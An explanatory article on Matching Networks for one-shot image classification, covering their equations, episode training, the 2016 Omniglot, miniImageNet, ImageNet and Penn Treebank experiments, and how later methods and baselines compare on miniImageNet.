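# Matching Networks and the miniImageNet one-shot learning benchmark

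## One-shot classification and how Matching Networks do it

Matching Networks are neural networks that sort images or other inputs into categories absent from their training data, given as little as one labelled example of each category. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), together with miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 categories that became a standard test of learning from few examples. Learning to recognise a category from a single labelled example is called one-shot learning. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to forecast when AI would reach this and other milestones.

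Vinyals and colleagues begin by noting that a child can learn the concept "giraffe" from one picture in a book, while the best deep learning systems of 2016 needed hundreds or thousands of examples. They attribute this mostly to such systems storing what they learn in their weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, so a standard classifier needs many updates to learn a new category. A nearest-neighbour classifier instead stores the labelled examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one, so it can handle a new category as soon as someone adds an example. However, its accuracy depends heavily on how closeness is measured, and comparing raw pixels works poorly. Matching Networks keep the nearest-neighbour procedure and train a network to supply the measure.

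### The task

Researchers test this ability with N-way k-shot tasks. The tester picks N categories not used in training and gives the system k labelled examples of each. These N × k examples form the support set. The system must then assign each new unlabelled item, called a query, to one of the N categories. Random guessing is right 1/N of the time regardless of k, which is 20% in a 5-way task and 5% in a 20-way task.

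"One-shot" describes only the new categories. Before testing, the network trains on many labelled images from other categories, 48,000 of them in miniImageNet's original split. It learns to turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers (64 in the paper's network for handwritten characters), so that images of the same category get similar lists.

### Two lines of earlier work

Matching Networks combine metric learning, which trains the measure of closeness itself, with neural networks that have external memory. Goldberger, Hinton and colleagues (2004) did metric learning with neighbourhood component analysis. Their algorithm picks a neighbour for each training point at random, favouring near points, and adjusts a linear transformation of the data so that the neighbour has the same label as often as possible. Salakhutdinov and Hinton, in *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class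 Neighbourhood Structure*, replaced the linear transformation with a multilayer neural network. Siamese networks, which Koch and colleagues applied to one-shot learning in 2015, pass two images through the same network and learn to predict whether they show the same category. At test time, a siamese network gives the query the label of the single most similar example. Matching Networks instead use a weighted combination of all the labels in the support set, which is the main difference according to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020).

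An external memory is a store of vectors that a network reads by attention. The network compares a query with every stored vector and retrieves an average weighted towards the best matches. *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017) explains that one-shot learning needs such a store to be volatile during training yet persist between examples. Santoro and colleagues met this need in 2016 with a memory-augmented network that reads labelled examples one after another. It writes new information to either the least recently used slot or the most recently used one, as *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017) describes. Vinyals and colleagues adopted the idea of training a network to learn quickly, but they treat the examples as a set. A Matching Network uses the support set as its memory, so it has no writing rule to learn.

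### From similarities to a label

Let the support set $S$ hold $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an image and its label, and let $\hat{x}$ be the query. (The paper writes $k$ for this total, which collides with the $k$ of k-shot.) One network, $g$, embeds the support images, and another, $f$, embeds the query; the two may be the same network. The method then takes the cosine similarity $c$ between the query's embedding and each support embedding. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, read as directions in space: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle, −1 if they are opposite. A softmax turns the cosines into positive weights that sum to one:

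$$a(\hat{x},x_i)=\frac{e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\,g(x_i))}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\,g(x_j))}}$$

The last step adds up the labels by weight, which is equation 1 of the paper:

$$P(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x},S)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a(\hat{x},x_i)\,y_i$$

One referee, in the NIPS reviews of *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), complained that the paper never defined $y_i$, the labels being added, and supposed each was a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the position of the right category and 0 elsewhere. Vinyals later confirmed this on Twitter, according to a blog walk-through also titled *Matching networks for one shot learning*. With one-hot labels, the sum gives a probability for each category, and the system answers with the most probable one.

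Equation 1 leaves the choice of $a$ open, and two choices connect it to older methods. If $a$ is zero for the $b$ support items furthest from the query and $1/(n-b)$ for the rest, the equation becomes a vote among the $n-b$ nearest neighbours. With five items and $b=4$, the prediction is the nearest item's label. If $a$ is a kernel, a function that falls off smoothly with distance, the equation resembles kernel density estimation, which places a small bump around every example and adds up the bumps to find how densely each category fills the region near the query. The softmax weights sum to one, so the result is a weighted average of labels rather than a density, and Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste (2018), in *TADAM*, call it kernel label regression. The equation can also be read as a memory lookup, in which the support images are keys, the labels are the values stored under them, and the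 query retrieves a blend of values weighted by how well it fits each key.

Matching Networks keep the same weights when the categories change. A new support set immediately gives a new classifier, whose memory use grows with the number of examples.

### A worked example

Suppose the query in a 5-way 1-shot task has cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.2 with the five support images. The exponentials of these similarities add up to 6.73, and dividing each exponential by that total gives the class probabilities.

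| Category | Cosine | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| E | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

The network correctly picks A, but with a probability of only 0.37, even though the match looks clear from the cosines. The probability is this low because a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the highest probability any category can get is $e/(e+4e^{-1})$, or about 0.65, which requires its support image to have cosine 1 and the other four to have cosine −1.

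That case also requires the four wrong support images to share one embedding, which would make them indistinguishable. To classify all five categories equally well, the network can do no better than spread their embeddings evenly, with a cosine of −1/4 between any two. A query whose embedding exactly matches that of its own support image then gets a probability of about 0.47 for the correct class. *CosFace* (2018), a face recognition paper, gives a bound that relates the reachable probability to the number of classes and a factor that multiplies the cosines. With five classes and a factor of 1, the bound gives the same 0.47.

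The low ceiling does not affect which category is chosen here. The exponential preserves order, so in a one-shot task the category with the highest cosine always gets the highest probability. Multiplying all five cosines by ten raises A's probability from 0.37 to 0.997 but does not change the answer.

With several examples per category, the multiplier can change the predicted category because the weights within each category are added together. Suppose one category's two examples have cosines of 0.9 and −0.5 with the query, and another's both have 0.5. Without the multiplier, the second category has the higher total (3.30 against 3.07 before normalisation). With a multiplier of ten, the example with cosine 0.9 has by far the largest weight, so the first category has a much higher total.

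### Full context embeddings

In the version above, $g$ embeds each support image independently of the others, and $f$ embeds the query independently of the support set. Vinyals and colleagues call such embeddings myopic. *Few-Shot Learning via Embedding Adaptation with Set-to-Set Functions* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the drawback: the features that best separate a cat from a tiger may be noise for separating a cat from a dog. Full context embeddings (FCE) let the whole support set influence how the network embeds each item. They use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running state from each step to the next.

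For the support set, an ordinary image network $g'$ first embeds each image. A bidirectional LSTM then runs over the results twice, from first to last and from last to first, and the final embedding adds its two states to the original:

$$g(x_i,S)=\overrightarrow{h}_i+\overleftarrow{h}_i+g'(x_i)$$

Because $g'(x_i)$ is part of the sum, the LSTM only has to supply a correction for the company in which the image appears.

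The query goes through a different procedure, in $K$ steps. An image network $f'$ computes its features. At each step the model compares its current state $h_{k-1}$ with every support embedding, this time by dot product, and a softmax over the results gives weights for an average of the support embeddings, the read-out $r_{k-1}$. An LSTM takes in the query's features, the current state and the read-out, and the model adds the query's features to its output to get the next state:

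$$r_{k-1}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a(h_{k-1},g(x_i))\,g(x_i)$$

$$\hat{h}_k,\,c_k=\mathrm{LSTM}\big(f'(\hat{x}),\,[h_{k-1},r_{k-1}],\,c_{k-1}\big),\qquad h_k=\hat{h}_k+f'(\hat{x})$$

Here $k$ counts steps and $c_k$ is the LSTM's internal cell, unrelated to the cosine. After the last step, $h_K$ is the query's embedding $f(\hat{x},S)$, and the model classifies the query by cosine and softmax as before. The repeated reads let the model ignore some support items and focus on others. FCE raised accuracy by roughly two percentage points on miniImageNet and made no difference on handwritten characters.

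The support-side embedding has a flaw because its LSTM needs the images in some order, but a support set has none. Five images can be ordered in 120 ways, and the LSTM may embed them differently in each, so shuffling the support set could change the prediction. One of the NIPS referees asked how the items had been ordered and how sensitive the results were to the order; the paper gives no rule for ordering them. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, likewise objected that FCE "imposes an arbitrary ordering on the support set".

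Vinyals had described this problem a year earlier in *Order Matters* (Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur, 2015), which argued that swapping two elements of a set should not change its encoding, and collected cases in which input order affected how well a network learned. In one case, reversing the English sentences improved a machine translation system by 5 points on BLEU, the usual score for translations. The paper's remedy was the attention read, a weighted sum that doesn't depend on the order of the memory. Matching Networks use this remedy for the query but not for the support set. The query reads support embeddings that already depend on the order, so the query's embedding depends on the order too.

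How much this lowers accuracy is harder to establish. Ye and colleagues compared four ways of adapting support embeddings to one another. On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, the bidirectional LSTM came last, behind three methods that ignore order. With a small image network, it scored 52.1%, slightly below the 52.6% of a baseline with no adaptation, while the best method, a Transformer, reached 55.2%. Ye and colleagues attribute the LSTM's result only partly to its dependence on order. The four methods also differ in other ways, and this LSTM adapted only the support embeddings, so it is not an exact copy of FCE.

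### Training by episodes

The second half of the proposal is a training principle, "test and train conditions must match". If the test will consist of small tasks with new categories, training should too, with the categories changing every time. Each training step is therefore an episode, a miniature test built from the training categories. The procedure draws a few categories, say cats and dogs, then draws a support set and a separate batch of queries from them. It has the network classify the queries using the support set and adjusts the weights to improve the result. Episodes are plentiful because 80 training categories allow about 24 million choices of five, even before counting the possible choices of images.

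The objective is equation 6 in the conference version of *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*:

$$\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\;E_{L\sim T}\Big[E_{S\sim L,\,B\sim L}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\log P_{\theta}(y\mid x,S)\Big]\Big]$$

In this objective, $P_\theta(y\mid x,S)$ is the probability that equation 1 gives to the correct label $y$ of a query $x$, and $\theta$ is all the weights in $f$ and $g$. The sum runs over the batch of queries $B$. The inner expectation averages over support sets and batches drawn from a set of categories $L$, and the outer one averages over category sets drawn from the task distribution $T$. In the worked example, the query contributes log 0.37, or about −1.0. A blind guess among five would contribute −1.6, and the most the query could contribute is −0.43, because of the 0.65 ceiling on its probability.

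Every operation in a Matching Network is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the embeddings directly for one-shot classification. Siamese training, by contrast, trains a network to judge one pair at a time. In a Matching Network, a query only has to lie closer to the support images of its own class than to the rest, which is all that an N-way task requires.

The cosine's narrow range matters in training, though it does no harm when the network answers a one-shot query. In training, each query produces a signal to raise the cosine for its correct category, with a strength of one minus that category's probability. In the worked example the strength is 0.63, although the network already has the answer right. If B had been the correct category, the network would have been clearly wrong, yet the strength would have been only 0.80. Easy queries therefore contribute nearly as much to the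 training signal as hard ones. With cosines multiplied by ten, the corresponding strengths (per unit of the multiplier) are 0.003 and 0.998, so almost the whole signal comes from the mistake.

Oreshkin and colleagues analysed this effect and tested it on Snell and colleagues' prototypical networks, which compare a query with the average embedding of each category. With one example per category, the average is the example itself, so the two methods are the same if they use the same distance measure. Snell and colleagues had found that cosine performed much worse than Euclidean distance, and suspected this was because an average is not the natural centre of a cluster under cosine. Oreshkin and colleagues found that a well-chosen multiplier raised the cosine version's accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks by about 14 percentage points, level with Euclidean distance. This suggests that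 scale was the main cause, though they measured the gain with five examples per category, not one. They also found that the multiplier can be too large, because the network then learns nothing from queries it already classifies correctly.

*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used Matching Networks and randomly reassigned the label numbers after every update, to keep the network from tying a category to a fixed label. A network that takes labels as input needs this precaution, but in equation 1 the labels enter only in the final sum, so renumbering them doesn't change the objective.

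Training conditions do not have to match test conditions exactly. Snell and colleagues got better results in 5-way tests by training on episodes with 20 or 30 categories, perhaps because harder episodes force the model to make finer distinctions.

### Costs

Vinyals and colleagues name two drawbacks. One is that every gradient update takes more computation as the support set grows, because the network must embed every support item and compare each query with all of them. FCE adds more computation, since the LSTM has to process the support set in sequence and every query reads the whole set $K$ times. This hardly matters with five or 25 support images, but it would with thousands of categories. The paper mentions sparse and sampling-based methods as a way to reduce the computation.

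The other, more serious drawback is that episodes prepare the network for tasks like those it trained on. Vinyals and colleagues say the model will not work once new tasks differ too much from the training tasks, and they saw a mild form of this problem. When they trained on photographs of everything except dogs and then tested on dog breeds, Matching Networks did about one percentage point worse than nearest-neighbour matching on an ordinary classifier's features. They attribute this to training episodes that mixed categories at random, so the network rarely had to separate near-identical ones, as it did in every dog task. They expected that drawing training episodes from groups of similar categories would help, but left the experiment for later.

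## The 2016 experiments on characters, photographs and sentences

Vinyals and colleagues tested Matching Networks on handwritten characters, photographs and news sentences, always using categories held out of training. On images, they compared the method with several baselines. The simplest matched raw pixels. For another, the "baseline classifier", they trained an ordinary classification network on the training categories, then used its last-layer features for nearest-neighbour matching. On the characters, they also compared the method with a siamese network and with Santoro and colleagues' memory-augmented network.

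Some runs added fine-tuning, which adjusts the network's weights using only the support set, so the task remains one-shot. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the support set has only five images. The network overfits them badly, but fine-tuning still raised some scores.

### Handwritten characters

The Omniglot dataset contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, and 20 people drew each one. Vinyals and colleagues trained on 1,200 characters and tested on the other 423. They also rotated the drawings by multiples of 90 degrees to get more training data. Their network was small, with four convolutional layers that reduced a 28 by 28 pixel drawing to 64 numbers. These are the accuracies without fine-tuning:

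| Method | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot | 20-way 1-shot | 20-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.7% | 63.2% | 26.7% | 42.6% |
| Baseline classifier | 80.0% | 95.0% | 69.5% | 89.1% |
| Memory-augmented network | 82.8% | 94.9% | – | – |
| Siamese network | 96.7% | 98.4% | 88.0% | 96.5% |
| Matching Networks | 98.1% | 98.9% | 93.8% | 98.5% |

The baseline classifier used the same convolutional layers as the Matching Network, so the difference in their accuracy, 24 percentage points in the 20-way 1-shot task, comes mostly from how each was trained. The siamese network, which also learns by comparing images, closes most of that gap. Fine-tuning changed the siamese and Matching Network scores by 0.6 points at most. The memory-augmented network is a weaker comparison because that version had no convolutional layers.

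Vinyals and colleagues write that the siamese network does well with five examples per category but degrades rapidly with one. Its 20-way accuracy is 2.0 percentage points below that of Matching Networks with five examples and 5.8 points below with one, which supports the claim. The relative error rates don't support it, because Matching Networks make about half as many errors as the siamese network with one example (6.2% against 12.0%) and fewer than half as many with five (1.5% against 3.5%).

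They also tried the Omniglot-trained network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, without training it on any MNIST digits. Given one example of each of the ten digits, it got 72% right. The baseline classifier got about 63%, and Koch and colleagues had reported 70% for their siamese network. The advantage over the siamese network was much smaller than on Omniglot.

### How hard the Omniglot test was

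A NIPS referee asked Vinyals and colleagues whether they had divided Omniglot into training and test characters in the same way as its creators. They had not, and the difference made the test easier. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, explain that the original test uses 20 characters from a single alphabet, whereas Vinyals and colleagues drew characters from all the test alphabets together. Characters from the same alphabet tend to look more alike. The new version also had 1,200 training characters instead of the original 964, and counting each rotation as a separate character raised the number of training categories to 4,800.

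People had an error rate of 4.5% on the original test, which Lake and colleagues call an upper bound because their participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. Matching Networks had an error rate of 6.2% on an easier test, so the 2016 result doesn't show human-level performance even on characters.

To find out how much the changes mattered, Lake and colleagues retrained prototypical networks, which differ from Matching Networks in one-shot tasks only in their distance measure. The error rate was 4.0% on the easier test and 13.7% on the original single-alphabet test. Adding rotated characters to the training data lowered the error rate on the original test to 6.0%, so most of the difference seems to come from the extra training categories rather than from mixing alphabets. The run with rotations also used training episodes of 60 characters instead of 20, which may have helped.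 With only five alphabets to train on, which Lake and colleagues consider closer to human experience, the error rate rose to about 30%. Their own model, which represents each character as a small program for drawing it, stayed near 4%, but it had also been trained on recordings of people's pen strokes.

Their figures also cast doubt on the siamese baseline, which Vinyals and colleagues had reimplemented. Koch and colleagues' original siamese network had an error rate of 8.0% on the harder single-alphabet test, while the reimplementation had an error rate of 12.0% on the easier test. The original benefited from substantial data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), but a stronger siamese network would probably still have narrowed the 5.8-point gap in the 20-way task.

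### miniImageNet

ImageNet, the standard dataset for image recognition at the time, has 1,000 categories with about 1,200 photographs each. Experiments on the full dataset needed a lot of computing power and engineering work, so Vinyals and colleagues made miniImageNet to let researchers try out ideas quickly. They took 600 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet categories and shrank each one to 84 by 84 pixels. The resulting 60,000 images take up about 1.3 gigabytes uncompressed, small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

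They trained on 80 categories and tested on the other 20. Later researchers mostly used 64 for training, 16 for validation (choosing settings before the final test) and 20 for testing, as in *Memory Matching Networks for One-Shot Image Recognition* (2018). These are the 2016 results for 5-way tasks, where chance is 20%:

| Method | Fine-tuned | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | 23.0% | 26.6% |
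| Baseline classifier, cosine matching | No | 36.6% | 46.0% |
| Baseline classifier, cosine matching | Yes | 36.2% | 52.2% |
| Baseline classifier, new softmax layer | Yes | 38.4% | 51.2% |
| Matching Networks | No | 41.2% | 56.2% |
| Matching Networks | Yes | 42.4% | 58.0% |
| Matching Networks with FCE | No | 44.2% | 57.0% |
| Matching Networks with FCE | Yes | 46.6% | 60.0% |

The best version of Matching Networks was wrong more than half the time with one example per category, and 40% of the time with five. Its one-shot score was 8.2 points above the best baseline, but much of that gain came from FCE and fine-tuning. Without either, Matching Networks beat the same kind of matching on ordinary classifier features by 4.6 points, compared with 18 points on the corresponding Omniglot task.

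FCE helped more in the one-shot task, where it added 3.0 points without fine-tuning and 4.2 with it, than in the 5-shot task, where it added 0.8 and 2.0 points. Fine-tuning the baseline classifier with cosine matching slightly lowered its one-shot score but raised its 5-shot score by 6.2 points.

Since miniImageNet was new, there were no published scores to compare these results with. One NIPS referee wrote that the many new tasks made it very hard to judge how much progress the method represented. Another found it strange that the siamese network, the strongest competitor on Omniglot, was missing from the ImageNet experiments. The miniImageNet results therefore show an improvement over an ordinary classifier's features, but not over the best earlier one-shot method.

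### Full ImageNet

For the larger experiments, Vinyals and colleagues held out 118 ImageNet categories in two different ways. In one experiment they chose the categories at random. In the other they removed all 118 categories of dog. The baseline was Inception, one of the strongest image classifiers of the time, which they trained on the remaining 882 categories. The Matching Network started from Inception's trained weights, and they then trained it further on 5-way 1-shot episodes, with FCE. All the scores below are for 5-way tasks with one example per category:

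| Test categories | Raw pixels | Inception features | Matching Networks with FCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 random categories, held out | 42.0% | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| The other 882, used in training | 42.8% | 92.6% | 97.0% |
| 118 dog categories, held out | 41.4% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| The other 882, used in training | 43.0% | 90.0% | 96.4% |

On the random categories, Matching Networks cut the error rate from 12.4% to 6.8%. With Inception's features, a single support image, typically one that was cluttered or fairly uniform in colour, was sometimes the closest match for nearly every query. Matching Networks handled such images better. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of FCE from that of episode training, because the Matching Network used both.

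Dogs were much harder for both methods, and the extra training did not help. Vinyals and colleagues' explanation was that random training episodes seldom required distinctions as fine as those between dog breeds. The rest of the table is consistent with this, since the same network gained 6.4 points over Inception on the non-dog categories, where the tasks were more like those in its training.

An Inception network trained on all 1,000 categories, dogs included, scored about 99% on the dog tasks, so the other networks struggled because they had not been trained on dogs, not because the photographs were too hard to classify. The random test seldom posed this problem. Holding out 118 of the 1,000 categories at random removes only about 14 kinds of dog on average and leaves more than 100 in training, so a network tested on a new breed had usually learned to recognise many similar ones. The 93.2%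 therefore measures accuracy on new categories that closely resemble some in the training data, and the dog result shows how far accuracy can fall when the training data has no similar categories.

The abstract for Vinyals and colleagues on the proceedings website gives different figures from the one in the conference paper. On the website, accuracy rises from 82.2% to 87.8% on ImageNet and from 88% to 95% on Omniglot. In the paper, it rises from 87.6% to 93.2% and from 88.0% to 93.8%. The paper's figures match its tables, and the December 2017 revision keeps them. The website may have kept an abstract from an earlier draft. The ImageNet gain is 5.6 points in both versions.

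### Why one score is 93.2% and the other 46.6%

Both accuracies, 93.2% and 46.6%, come from 5-way 1-shot tasks with ImageNet photographs. The network that reached 93.2% started from Inception, a powerful backbone already trained on most of ImageNet, and trained on 882 categories, or roughly a million photographs. The miniImageNet network, which reached 46.6%, started from scratch and trained on only 80 categories and 48,000 photographs. Its pictures were also just 84 pixels wide, so they had lost much of their detail.

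The two experiments differed in number of categories, image size and backbone, and together these differences affected accuracy more than the matching method did. The baseline, nearest-neighbour matching on ordinary classifier features, scored 87.6% in the large experiment and 36.6% in the small one, a gap of 51 points. Matching Networks with FCE and no fine-tuning improved on the baseline by 5.6 points in the large experiment and 7.6 in the small one. No experiment in the paper varied the three factors separately, so their individual contributions are unknown.

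The raw-pixel scores suggest a further difference between the experiments. Pixel matching scored 42.0% on the random ImageNet categories and 23.0% on miniImageNet. Because it involves no training, neither the backbone nor the number of training categories can explain that gap. Oddly, pixel matching also did almost as well on dogs (41.4%) as on random categories, although learned features did much worse on dogs. Vinyals and colleagues do not comment on either result. They may have chosen or prepared the test images differently in each experiment, which is another reason not to compare the two headline scores directly.

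### Missing words

The last experiment used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Each sentence in the support set has one word removed, which serves as its label. The system then gets another sentence with a missing word and must choose which of five labels fits. In the paper's example, one support sentence is about paying creditors so many cents on the "dollar", and "dollar" is also the missing word in the query, which is about a currency's exchange rate in late New York trading.

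Vinyals and colleagues used 9,000 words for training and 1,000 others for testing, and the test sentences were also new. Matching Networks scored 32.4% with one example sentence per word, 36.1% with two and 38.2% with three, where chance was 20%. An LSTM language model trained on all the words scored 72.8%. It put each of the five candidate words into the gap and chose the one that made the sentence most probable. Vinyals and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because the model had already been trained on the words in many other sentences.

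The task is harder than the image tasks in one respect, because a photograph of a new category shows the object itself, while here the word is missing and the system has only the surrounding words to use. Two sentences can share a word and have little else in common, as the "dollar" example shows. The scores show that the method learned something about which contexts fit the same word, but not whether it did so better than other one-shot methods. The experiment included no other one-shot methods, an omission that one of the referees also pointed out.

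### Choosing among five categories

MIT Technology Review covered the work on 3 November 2016 under the headline "Machines Can Now Recognize Something After Seeing It Once". The photograph tests measured a narrower ability than the headline describes, because the system only had to choose which of five categories a picture belonged to, given an example of each. They didn't test whether it could recognize that a picture belonged to none of the five, or tell a new category from the hundreds it had learned in training. Vinyals and colleagues also didn't test people on these tasks, so their scores don't show how close the method came to human ability.

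Hariharan and Girshick (2016), in *Low-shot Visual Recognition by Shrinking and Hallucinating Features*, tested Matching Networks on a wider choice of 507 ImageNet categories, of which 311 were new and 196 were familiar from training. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the top five predictions, which would happen about 1% of the time by chance. On pictures from the new categories, Matching Networks reached 41.3% with one example of each new category and 71.8% with 20.

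This was a good result for the test. On the same ten-layer network, an ordinary classifier scored 14.1% with one example, and Hariharan and Girshick's own best method scored 32.8%. The result is still far below 93.2%, even though the test allowed five guesses. This is partly because there were more options to choose from, but Hariharan and Girshick's network was also weaker than Inception and had trained on 389 categories instead of 882.

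## What ten years of miniImageNet scores show

Later papers rarely compare their results with the 46.6% that Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2016. Most use a second version of miniImageNet, which Ravi and Larochelle introduced in *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning* (2017). It has 64 categories for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. The 2016 version had no validation categories, and its category list was not yet public.

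The two versions divide the data differently, and Snell and colleagues point out that the newer one also uses a different set of 100 categories, so a network trains on fewer categories and is tested on different photographs. For this reason, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) warn in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* that their numbers are not directly comparable with those of 2016. Papers still mix the versions up. *Learning to Learn with Indispensable Connections* (2023) credits the dataset to Ravi and Larochelle while citing Vinyals and colleagues, and says the categories are divided 64, 12 and 24.

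Ravi and Larochelle also reran Matching Networks on their version of miniImageNet. With FCE and no fine-tuning, the method scored 43.56% in 5-way 1-shot tasks. The most comparable 2016 figure is 44.2%, since the 46.6% included fine-tuning. In the rerun, FCE added 4.2 points with five examples per category but only 0.2 with one, down from 3.0 in 2016, so its one-shot benefit on miniImageNet is doubtful.

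### From 43.56% to the mid-sixties

The methods that followed mostly belong to meta-learning, in which a system trains on many small tasks in order to get better at learning new ones. These are some of the published 5-way scores on the newer split:

| Method | Backbone | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks (2017 rerun) | Four layers | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Prototypical networks | Four layers | 49.4% | 68.2% |
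| Relation networks | Four layers, wider | 50.4% | 65.3% |
| TADAM | ResNet-12 | 58.5% | 76.7% |
| LEO | WRN-28-10 | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.6% | 78.6% |
| FEAT | ResNet-12 | 66.8% | 82.1% |

A ResNet is a deep network with shortcut connections that skip over layers, and the number in its name is its depth. WRN-28-10 is a deeper and much wider relative. FEAT is the Transformer version of Ye and colleagues' embedding adaptation. Most of these scores are averages over several hundred test tasks, with an error margin of somewhat under one point, so small differences mean little.

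The 5.9-point step from Matching Networks to prototypical networks is weak evidence of progress in method, because in one-shot tasks the two differ only in their distance measure. Snell and colleagues had also trained prototypical networks on 30-way episodes. The lead disappeared when Chen and colleagues ran both methods in the same code with a four-layer backbone. Matching Networks scored 48.1%, while prototypical networks scored 44.4% after 5-way training and 47.7% after 30-way training. Chen and colleagues credit the better Matching Networks score to multiplying the cosine similarities by a constant before the softmax, the correction that Oreshkin and colleagues' analysis of scale recommends.

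Episode size also distorted the comparison between relation networks and prototypical networks. *Learning to Compare* (2017) introduced relation networks, which learn the similarity function itself, and notes that its training used only 5-way episodes. Relation networks lead by one point in the published results, but they led by 4.9 points when Chen and colleagues trained both on 5-way episodes.

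### How much came from the backbone

Ye and colleagues ran the same five methods on a small convolutional network and on a ResNet. Prototypical networks rose from 52.6% to 62.4% and FEAT from 55.2% to 66.8%. The larger backbone added 10 to 12 points, whereas the best and worst methods differed by about 3 points on the small network and 4 on the large one. The bidirectional LSTM, a relative of FCE, had not helped on the small network. On the ResNet it beat the unadapted baseline by 1.5 points, but it was still the weakest of the four forms of adaptation.

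Deeper backbones improve accuracy only up to a point. *Revisiting Metric Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) used plain nearest-neighbour matching and changed only the backbone. Accuracy rose by about 10 points from the older AlexNet and VGG designs to a deeper ResNet, then fell from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50.

Another way to measure the contribution of backbones and training recipes is to follow Matching Networks themselves. All these 5-way 1-shot scores come from the newer split:

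| Who ran it | Backbone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ravi and Larochelle | Four layers | 43.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Four layers | 48.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-10 | 54.5% |
| Laenen and Bertinetto, standard episodes | ResNet-12 | 58.9% |
| Laenen and Bertinetto, tuned episodes | ResNet-12 | 60.8% |

The last two scores are from Laenen and Bertinetto's *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning* (2020). They trained a simplified Matching Network, with Euclidean distance and without FCE. At test time they subtracted the average training embedding from each embedding and scaled the result to length one. For vectors of length one, the nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is also the nearest by cosine, so the one-shot decision rule is almost the same as in 2016.

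The score rises 17.2 points from the first row to the last. FEAT, the best method in the earlier table, scores 23.2 points above the 2017 rerun, so a method from 2016 could make roughly three quarters of that progress with a newer backbone and better training. Network depth explains only part of the 17.2-point gain. The first 4.6 points came with no change of backbone, and ResNet-10 and ResNet-12 have similar depth but scores 4.4 points apart. Chen and colleagues also used larger images for their ResNets (224 pixels wide instead of 84), so even the gain from switching to ResNet-10 isn't purely an effect of depth.

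### Plain classifiers as rivals

Chen and colleagues suspected that ordinary classifiers had looked weak in 2016 because nobody had trained them properly. Their baseline is a standard classifier for the 64 training categories. At test time they freeze its weights and train only a new final layer on the support set. A variant, Baseline++, scores each category by the cosine between the image's embedding and a learned vector for that category. They compared both with four meta-learning methods, using the same data augmentation for all six and averaging over 600 test tasks. One of the four, MAML, learns starting weights that need only a few updates to fit a new task.

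| Method | Four layers, 1-shot | Four layers, 5-shot | ResNet-18, 1-shot | ResNet-18, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.1% | 62.5% | 51.8% | 74.3% |
| Baseline++ | 48.2% | 66.4% | 51.9% | 75.7% |
| Matching Networks | 48.1% | 63.5% | 52.9% | 68.9% |
| Prototypical networks | 44.4% | 64.2% | 54.2% | 73.7% |
| MAML | 46.5% | 62.7% | 49.6% | 65.7% |
| Relation networks | 49.3% | 66.6% | 52.5% | 69.8% |

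With a ResNet-18, the plain baseline beat Matching Networks by more than 5 points when given five examples per class, but trailed by about a point when given one. The case against meta-learning is therefore much stronger for 5-shot tasks than for the one-shot tasks that Matching Networks were designed for.

Augmentation accounts for much of the baseline's recovery. Without it, the four-layer baseline scored 36.4% in one-shot tasks and 54.5% in five-shot tasks, 6 and 8 points less than with it. Chen and colleagues also repeated the 2016 comparison, using cosine similarity to match an ordinary classifier's features to the nearest support image. This method scored 44.2% in one-shot tasks, 4 points below Matching Networks. Vinyals and colleagues had found a similar gap of 4.6 points without FCE or fine-tuning. With the same matching, however, the features of Baseline++ reached 49.6%. That network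 had been trained with cosine comparisons but not in episodes. Matching Networks may therefore have benefited more from training with the comparison used at test time than from training on small tasks.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument with a stronger network in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*. They trained a ResNet-12 to classify all 64 training categories, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to the support set's embeddings. This baseline scored 62.0% on 1-shot tasks and 79.6% on 5-shot tasks. They say in the abstract that it outperforms the best few-shot methods, but MetaOptNet had scored 62.6% on 1-shot tasks, so the two were about tied there.

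They then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities as well as the correct labels, a technique called self-distillation. The scores rose to 64.8% and 82.1%, higher than those of the other methods they listed. Laenen and Bertinetto left self-distillation out of their own comparison because other methods could also use it to improve training.

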